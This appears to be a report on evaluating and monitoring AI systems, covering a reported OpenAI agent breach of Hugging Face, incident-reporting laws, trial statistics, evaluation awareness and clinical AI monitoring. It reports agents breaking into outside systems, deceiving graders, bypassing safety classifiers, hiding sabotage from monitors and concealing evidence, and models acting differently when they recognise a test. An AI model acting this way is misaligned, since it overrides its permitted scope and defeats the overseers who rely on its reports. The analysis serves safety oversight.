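OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running. The claim is plausible because the system reads agents' reasoning, and these agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. None of OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered the evaluations involved.

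The evidence is weaker than the statement suggests, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor catch more behavior of this kind for the investigation. The monitor should therefore do well on that incident, like the Toronto kidney model when its developers retested it on the scans that had revealed its fault.

OpenAI does not report how the monitors would have performed without hindsight. A better test would use records that were not used to improve the monitors, such as the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts of the agents that targeted outsiders in July. It should also measure false alarms, since a monitor that pages staff about every hacking exercise would also have caught this one.

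Paging staff more than a day before the breach would have given OpenAI less warning than it already had. An alert came on 27 June, 14 days before the breach, and the message board was first seen more than six weeks before it. Another page would have helped only if staff had responded by pausing the agents. The 30-minute rule is therefore at least as important as the improved monitors, but it has not been tested on an incident of this size.

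### Who has to report an incident

Tests with patients or other participants already come with reporting duties. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents during real-world tests to the national market surveillance authority. In US studies of medical devices, the investigator must report unexpected serious problems associated with the device to the sponsor and the ethics board. The sponsor then reports its evaluation to the FDA, the board and the other investigators. Less serious adverse events go into the study's records but usually do not require an urgent report.

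| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Do they cover a model still in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Yes, in an approved real-world test of a high-risk system |
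| FDA device-study rules | Unexpected serious problems associated with the device | 10 working days for each report | Yes, if the tool is a medical device under study |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Yes, for large developers, if the event meets the definition |

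The EU and FDA duties in the table would not have covered the OpenAI tests, which had no human participants and were not studies of a medical device. It remains disputed whether the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models apply to testing.

SB 53 applies whether or not a developer has released its model. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers frontier models from the start of training and requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use. But it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

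The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no harm occurs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out this deceptive behavior. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion might not have applied, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

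OpenAI would still have had grounds to argue that the incident fell outside this category. It found that agents had tried to deceive the programs that graded them, but saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorized access by models from Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

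New York's deadline is shorter, but the definition of a reportable event matters more. San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." A spokesman for the bill's author said these could include events that had not yet led to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, so it may not cover many of these near misses.

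Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report unauthorized internet access by an agent, and the reporting period had started on 26 May. The report would have been due by 29 May under a 72-hour limit, or by 10 June under a 15-day limit. Both dates are at least a month before the break-in. If the law had covered only incidents that caused injury or catastrophic damage, OpenAI would not have had to report the access, even with a one-hour deadline.

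Much of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the request as one for monitoring during training and evaluation, not only after deployment.

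A duty to report near misses would be more useful if it named specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or logging in to an outsider's system. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, a small team could read a report on each case, so regulators might not need to worry about receiving too many.

Reporting an incident to a regulator does not guarantee that victims find out. California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts them from public-records requests. It does not require a developer to notify a company whose systems its model has entered. Developers therefore need their own rule stating who will contact an affected company and within how many hours.

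## How much a clean test result shows

Many tests end without an alert or an injury. The number of trials limits how much such a clean result proves, however well the team ran the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial carries the same chance of harm, p, and the outcome of one trial has no effect on the others. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n trials go well is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

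(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without harm, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 in n.

For AMIE's 100 chats without a stop, the limit is about 3%. But Brodeur and colleagues changed the underlying model halfway through, and 50 clean chats with one version rule out only rates above about 5.8%. Pooling the two halves is reasonable if the versions are equally safe, but there were too few chats to establish that. For a clinic that held 10,000 chats a year, a rate of 3% would mean 300 chats that a physician would have stopped, and 5.8% would mean 580. The true rate may be far lower, but the study was too small to show whether it is.

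The same equation gives the number of trials a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once.

| True rate of harm | Chance of seeing it in 100 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

A clean test result can miss rare behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers during internal use and very rarely started other agents with permission checks disabled. Monitors found such behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked, so a test would need at least 30,000 similar outputs to have a good chance of including one case.

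Testing for catastrophic failures soon requires an impractically large sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI has a new model answer real conversations from an earlier model's use. They note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million of them. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take 30 million conversations. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias.

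The observations also have to be independent. In the Woebot trial, reviewers found no forbidden advice or offensive language in 2,207 replies. If those replies were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.14% per reply. But they went to only 81 people, and replies to the same person tend to be similar. If we count people instead of replies, the trial rules out only a problem that affects more than about 3.6% of users.

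The rule also applies only if any harm would count against the tool. Deaths and hospital visits happen without AI too, so a team has to compare groups with and without the tool to find out whether it causes more of them. That takes many more people, which is why the Kenyan researchers estimated they would need over 100,000 patients.

A reported rate of 0% has the same limits. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Even 50 cases would be enough to show that Astra had improved on Sol, but Astra's true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations,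 noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Checking the results before the end

A safety board wants to look at the data before the trial ends. But an ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless tool, and repeating the test at each look increases the overall risk. If the board of the bypass surgery trial applied such a test after 200, 400, 600 and 800 patients, that risk would be about 13%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

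A team can use a method that stays valid whenever the team decides to stop testing. It works like a series of bets against the tool. Suppose a tool is acceptable if it handles at least 95% of cases correctly, and the team suspects it handles only 80%. The team starts with a score of 1. After a correct result, it multiplies the score by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. After an error, it multiplies the score by 0.20/0.05, or 4. If the score reaches 20, the team concludes that the tool is not acceptable.

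| Cases so far | Latest results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Three correct | 0.60 |
| 4 | One error | 2.4 |
| 8 | Four correct | 1.2 |
| 9 | One error | 4.8 |
| 11 | Two correct | 3.4 |
| 12 | One error | 13.6 |
| 15 | Three correct | 8.1 |
| 16 | One error | 32.6 |

The team can stop after 16 cases, with four errors. If the tool were correct 95% of the time, the average multiplier would be 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 4, which rounds to 1, so the bets would be fair. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The risk of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5% even if the team checks the score after every case.

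The method also suits rarer harms. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 and the team suspects the true rate is 1 in 100, each harm multiplies the score by 10 and each harmless case reduces it by just under 1%. Two harms within the first 179 cases would be enough to stop. One harm by itself would never be enough, although a team may have good ethical reasons to stop after a single death.

Proving that a tool is safe takes as long as before. A team that wants to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 can start with a score of 1 and bet that no harm will occur, multiplying the score by 1/0.999 after each clean case. The score reaches 20 after 2,995 cases, the same number that the rule of three requires. A single harm reduces the score to zero, and the team cannot then reset it to 1 and ignore the harm. If a tool causes harm in 3% of chats and the team restarts its count after every failed repair,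 it will get 100 clean chats in a row after an average of about 670 chats.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results, which helps it find groups of cases that a tool handles badly. They tested this on a system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories and was only 79% for mental health. The auditor learned from the text alone to focus on the weak categories. In some of the paper's experiments, about 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion.

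In simulations where the fault was confined to chemistry questions, less capable auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty system. The statistics were correct, since the system had passed those audits, but a reader could easily conclude that the system was sound. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a valid procedure cannot reliably pass a system before the auditor has used all the cases set aside for finding a fault. A team can therefore stop early only if it has found a fault. In their experiments, auditors looked for groups making up at least 5% of cases, with accuracy below about 85%, so the results do not show that 20 cases can detect a rare but serious harm.

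### Why the true rate can exceed the limit

The formula applies only to people and situations like those in the test. Suppose a trial excludes a group that makes up 5% of later users, and the tool harms 20% of that group. The overall rate of harm after release will be at least 1%, but even a trial of a million people could miss it. AMIE's results likewise provide little information about pregnant patients, whom the researchers excluded.

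Developers of general models face this problem because they often test with invented or unusually difficult requests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Williams and colleagues compared tests made from difficult prompts with their method of replaying ordinary conversations. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts in seven.

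Replaying was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of its 20 category forecasts were more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the test software differed from the released product, so a test can give misleading results even when it uses real users' questions.

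The limit also assumes that the observer notices every harm. If observers catch only half, n trials provide as much evidence as n/2 perfectly observed ones, and AMIE's 3% limit rises to about 6%. At the 32% detection rate of Anthropic's monitor on its hardest test, 3,000 clean records would provide as much evidence as about 960 perfectly observed ones. AMIE's supervisors recorded any stops in a short survey immediately after each chat, so the count of zero would not include a missed diagnosis discovered two weeks later. Agents can also leave out what an observer needs to know. Forkast reports that in 76% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol continued an act of sabotage in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it.

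Finally, the tool may change after the test. A developer that runs 300 tests on each new version can rule out only rates above 1% for the latest one, however many earlier versions passed. Smaller changes to a released version can matter too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. OpenAI's updates to the instructions it gives a released model may explain part of this variation, as may changes in what people ask.

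### Models that recognize a test

A recent AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness". The model may mention in its written reasoning that the input looks like a test, or this recognition may show up only in its internal activity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic took conversations from its automated behavioral tests and removed those that mentioned testing. It then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation." About 29% of the remaining conversations showed signs of unspoken awareness, which Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported as 29% of transcripts.

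The figure depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Only 7.6% of the model's individual turns showed awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Anthropic found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from employees' coding sessions. The model could therefore often distinguish these tests from ordinary work.

Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on the scenarios that produced the most awareness, so the 29% figure does not mean that 29% of the test results were wrong. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in an early version of the model, misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The effects on deception and self-preservation were limited. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it.

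A cautious tester could discard every conversation with signs of awareness. If 1,000 conversations were clean and the tester discarded 29% of them, the limit would rise only from 0.30% to 0.42%. But the tester would also lose much of the evidence about the behavior that worries testers most, because awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes work with little supervision, and the discovery of wrongdoing.

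Newer models show more awareness, although Anthropic now measures it differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the company's threshold in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript reaches the threshold only if the awareness appears to influence something the model does. The 43% is therefore not comparable with the earlier 29%, and is in one respect more worrying, because the earlier measure counted awareness that might have had no effect. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness improves or worsens the model's behavior, or by how much.

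A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of the possible effect. It gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2, the counterpart of Mythos 5.2 for general use, cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. At a cheating rate of 7%, ten runs have a 48% chance of all being clean, compared with less than 2% at a rate of 34%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it tentative.

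Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did better in real use than in OpenAI's safety tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misinforming it about this worsened them. The gap between real use and tests was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

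These results may fit together, because the sentence in peralice's experiment told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured its behavior, which revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. If so, developers need to know what a model thinks a test is for, as well as how many tests it recognizes. A model that guesses the purpose correctly may produce a clean result that overstates its safety.

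An unusually clean result can be a reason for concern. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident already reported, a model had instructed another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR argues that a traditional test before release cannot determine whether a model is hiding bad behavior, because investigators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

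Making tests more like real use removes many of the clues that they are tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its commands can affect live systems, so the researchers had another model imitate the results of those commands. When that model had only basic information, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real thing 11.6% of the time. When it also had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what would be expected by chance. Those sessions were coding work by OpenAI's own staff, for which the company had unusually complete records.

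## What monitoring after release adds

Even a well-run test covers only some of the people a tool will affect and the situations in which it will be used. Monitoring after release can reveal harms too rare to appear in any trial, and faults that develop only later. But the people whose experience provides this evidence already rely on the tool, and most of them never agreed to take part in a study.

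### What the monitoring consists of

The most direct way to monitor a tool's performance is to compare its outputs with what happened afterward, as in a silent trial, except that people are now acting on the outputs. Drift detection compares the data the tool receives now with the data it received during testing. It can give an early warning because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but a change in the data does not always make a tool less accurate.

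Developers also collect complaints and ratings from users. Incident databases, such as the FDA's MAUDE database for medical devices, gather reports of harm from many organizations. In an audit, someone from outside the team examines the tool and its records.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, divide monitoring into six categories. Their report, NIST AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The categories cover:

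- functionality: whether the tool still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: how people use the tool, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality
- security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people's well-being

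A hospital that tracked only accuracy would cover just the first category. It could miss operational faults, such as the outage that stopped the rib-fracture software in Taipei for 14 days. It could also miss staff ignoring sound advice, as clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did.

Many of the obstacles Rao and colleagues found stem from missing information. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer, which may arrive late, cost a lot to establish or never become available. A hospital usually learns whether a patient had sepsis, but nobody checks most of the advice a chatbot gives. Workshop participants expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. They also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Each incident database also has its own criteria, so a count of incidents is a poor measure of the rate of harm.

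Companies also have little incentive to publish incidents, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published findings but did not measure how common each obstacle is.

### How it compares with safeguards in testing

| | Safeguards in testing | Monitoring after release |
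|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Often tens to thousands; nobody acts on the output in a silent trial | Everyone who uses the tool or whom it affects |
| Rarest harm it can find | About 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 participants | Much rarer, if someone notices and reports it |
| Delay | Seconds to weeks, if someone is watching | Days to years |
| Access to true outcomes | Researchers can plan scans and follow-up calls | Often poor, and the tool's use can change the outcomes |
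| Power to stop | A supervisor, safety board or software can halt the test | The developer or hospital can withdraw the tool, unless its weights are public |
| Consent | Participants normally give it; outsiders whom an agent reaches do not | Users accept terms of service; patients may not know about the tool |
| Cost | High per person, but ends with the study | Low per person, but continues for as long as people use the tool |
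| Who bears the harm | Participants, staff and sometimes outsiders | Users, patients and the public |

Monitoring after release is better than trials at finding rare harms, but its advantage is smaller than the number of users suggests. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users a week and seriously harms one in a million of them. No trial could be large enough to find this reliably, yet the chatbot would harm 500 people every week. If one in 100 of them reported it, the developer would receive five reports a week and would have to recognize, among all the other complaints, that the five were related.

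Monitoring works faster when users can see the fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI later explained that results had generally looked good in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on small groups of real users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over these expert testers.

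Once the problem was clear, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A very large number of people could therefore have encountered the problem before the company responded, even though it did so within days.

People can see flattery directed at them, but when a sepsis tool fails to raise an alert, neither the patient nor the nurse sees anything to report. Such faults can last for years unless someone compares the tool's outputs with patients' outcomes.

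### The sepsis model that hospitals adopted first and tested later

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its performance at their hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays they studied. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%.

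The model also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. It added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

The hospital could have found this fault in a two-week silent trial, without years of use. It had about eight sepsis cases a day, so the trial would have included roughly 112. If the model caught a third of them, the hospital could have concluded that the model's true sensitivity was probably between 24% and 42%, which would have been reason enough to keep the alerts switched off.

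The trial would also have needed a good definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition based on billing codes. The researcher considered that definition imprecise and not meaningful for patients. A hospital that used the same definition in a silent trial could have approved the model.

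The results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies that found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work well at another, especially one with sicker patients.

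Epic has since redesigned the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that version 2 was released in November 2022 and trained on local data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 versus 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

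The sepsis tool still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Even 60% overstates the model's sensitivity. Version 2 does not give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there to about 42%, although doctors may have recognized many of them without an alert.

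The study appeared more than three years after version 2 came out. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1. All four health systems in the study had started using version 2 before the researchers collected their data. Early adoption can rule out silent testing, the safest way to test a tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

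Testing the sepsis alerts in live use also made the results harder to interpret. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order them, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction. A silent trial would have avoided this problem. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, so the alerts probably did not inflate the results much.

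### Three devices in 1,357

The lack of evidence goes well beyond sepsis. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three had trials that measured outcomes important to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

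The main reason is that most of these devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may have little clinical evidence behind it. Manufacturers can therefore sell a device without showing that patients do better when doctors use it.

The figure of three is probably somewhat low. The researchers found trials through links in FDA documents and searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names, so they could have missed a hospital's own study that used a different name. They also note that the FDA monitors devices in ways that are not public, so a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight is missing. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that doctors rarely have public evidence of benefit.

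Recalls show that monitoring after release catches some faults. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 authorized AI devices that linked 6% to recalls. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Some of the faults were presumably present from the start, and a silent or supervised trial might have found them before patients depended on the devices.

### Drift, and tools that only seem to drift

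A tool that passed its silent trial may become less accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. This fault did not exist during the trial, so only continued monitoring can reveal it. The monitoring results are easy to misread, however, because a useful tool changes the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose that in a silent trial, 30 of every 100 patients whom a tool flags later deteriorate. After release, nurses examine flagged patients sooner and prevent half of those cases, so only 15 in 100 deteriorate. The share of correct alerts seems to have fallen from 30% to 15%. A hospital that had promised to switch the tool off if this share fell below 20% would do so even though the tool was helping patients.

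Poursoltan and colleagues describe several ways to separate the two explanations. The best is to randomly assign patients or wards to use the tool, if this is ethical and affordable. A hospital can also introduce the tool in one ward at a time and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. A third way is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only one triggers an alert, so a clear difference in their outcomes probably comes from the response to the alert.

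These comparisons take planning. If every ward starts using the tool on the same day and nobody records how staff respond to its alerts, the hospital may never learn whether the tool works.

### Monitoring a brain-scan reader without confirmed diagnoses

Hospitals usually check radiology AI by having radiologists label a small sample of old scans, which is slow and leaves most results unchecked. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested a faster method on an FDA-cleared device that detects brain bleeds on CT scans.

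The method uses five other models of varied design, trained to do the same job as the device. Each independently classifies the scan as showing a bleed or not, and software counts how many agree with the device. If all five agree, the radiologist should have more confidence in the device's answer. If the device reports a bleed and at most two of the five agree, the radiologist should have less confidence. For a negative answer, confidence should fall only if all five disagree. The method does not need a confirmed diagnosis or access to the device's inner workings, which manufacturers normally keep private.

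The researchers then compared the results with the correct answers for 2,919 scans.

| Agreement with the device | Device correct | Device wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, since the device was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one model disagreed. But the device was wrong on 138 scans where no model disagreed. Fang and colleagues call this a small percentage of cases, about 4%, but it is 23% of the device's 592 errors. Most of these scans showed very small bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, which are hard for radiologists too.

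Warnings also take up radiologists' time. In a setting where 5% of scans show a bleed, Fang and colleagues estimated that warnings about the device's positive answers could improve accuracy on those answers by 38% relative to the device alone, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. For negative answers, the gain was only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. A hospital with few bleeds might therefore use the warnings only for positive answers. The estimates assume that radiologists would correct the errors they were warned about, which busy radiologists may not always do.

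The same method could help detect drift, a use the study suggests but did not test. All five models agreed with the device on 55% of the scans in the study. If a hospital normally saw a similar figure and it fell to 40% in the week after a new scanner arrived, staff would have a reason to investigate before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis. They would still need to find out whether the device or the five models had become less accurate. If the new scanner caused all six to make the same errors, agreement would not fall.

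*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. The method also needs a large set of labeled scans for each new task, which a small hospital may not have. The paper suggests requiring vendors to enable monitoring before hospitals can use their products, with oversight from a professional body such as the American College of Radiology. Outside oversight would matter because a vendor that trained the monitor and the device on the same scans could give both the same blind spots.

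### When a test has fewer protections than the product

Patients in a clinical trial often have more protection than later users. AMIE's supervising physicians, for example, were there only for the study. General AI models, however, can have fewer protections during testing than after release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without several of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers.

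OpenAI later tested how much difference those protections make. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. It compared the short, general instructions it uses when evaluating research models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, switching to the Codex setup could reduce the rate of such compromises by more than 99%.

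OpenAI also tested Codex's "auto-review" mode on runs from the break-in. In this mode, a second model examines actions that need extra permissions before they happen, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging despite the misses, because an attack takes many steps and staff could have stopped a run after the first flag.

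These results suggest that OpenAI already had protections that could have made the break-in much less likely. The results are hard to judge precisely because OpenAI does not report the original rate or the number of runs. Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a large evaluation. If agents originally compromised outside systems in half of all runs, they would still do so in one run in 200, or four or five times in a single pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks.

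Leaving every customer protection on would defeat the purpose of a capability evaluation. OpenAI's customer filters would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so a low score would reflect the filters rather than the models' ability. OpenAI also uses these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it cannot assume those safeguards will work.

Evaluators can remove some protections and keep others. A filter that refuses to help with hacking hides the ability they want to measure. An instruction to attack only approved targets, or a reviewer that blocks connections to anything else, mainly limits where the model uses that ability, so it can usually stay on. These limits could still lower the score if they make the model too cautious, but evaluators can check this by running some solvable tasks with and without them.

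Developers also need to separately evaluate the model with every customer protection switched on, because people will use that version. A capability evaluation can't replace this test, since a model that behaves badly without its protections may behave well with them. A good result with the protections on also doesn't make it safe to run the unprotected model in a weak sandbox.

### What to carry over from testing to release

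Rao and colleagues list two open questions about moving from testing to release: which measures can carry over and what should trigger a new evaluation. The trials and incidents provide at least partial answers.

A trial's stop criterion usually needs to be restated as a rate after release. Halting after two serious injuries makes sense among 50 participants, but among 100,000 users, two injuries unrelated to the tool may happen every day. The hospital should record how often such events happen without the tool and suspend use if the rate exceeds a set limit. For a tool that raises alerts, it should also keep the silent trial's figures for missing data, alerts per day and the share of alerts that were correct. Each hospital needs its own figures, as the different thresholds for the Epic model show.

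The logs should keep the same format after release so that analysts can compare them with the logs from testing. They need to record the tool's version, its inputs and outputs, whether anyone saw the output, and what that person did next. Without the last two, analysts cannot distinguish drift from the effects of a successful alert. Access to personal details should be limited, but investigators must be able to trace a serious event back to the patient.

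Someone must also keep the power to stop the tool. In a trial this may be the supervisor or safety board, but their roles usually end with the study. The hospital should name a successor before then and give that person authority to switch off the tool without the vendor's permission. Staff also need a fallback they practice using, because a hospital that can't manage without its sepsis alerts will hesitate to suspend them even when it has good reason.

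Poursoltan and colleagues list possible responses to a problem, including adjusting the tool, narrowing its use, adding human review, suspending it and withdrawing it. A team could decide before release which findings would lead to which response and how much testing to repeat.

| Finding after release | Immediate response | Testing before full use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Data or alert rates move outside the range seen in testing | Check the data feed and warn staff | A short silent trial |
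| The tool performs worse for one group of patients | Stop using it for that group | A silent trial with enough patients from that group |
| Staff often ignore correct alerts | Keep the tool but change the alerts or training | Supervised use |
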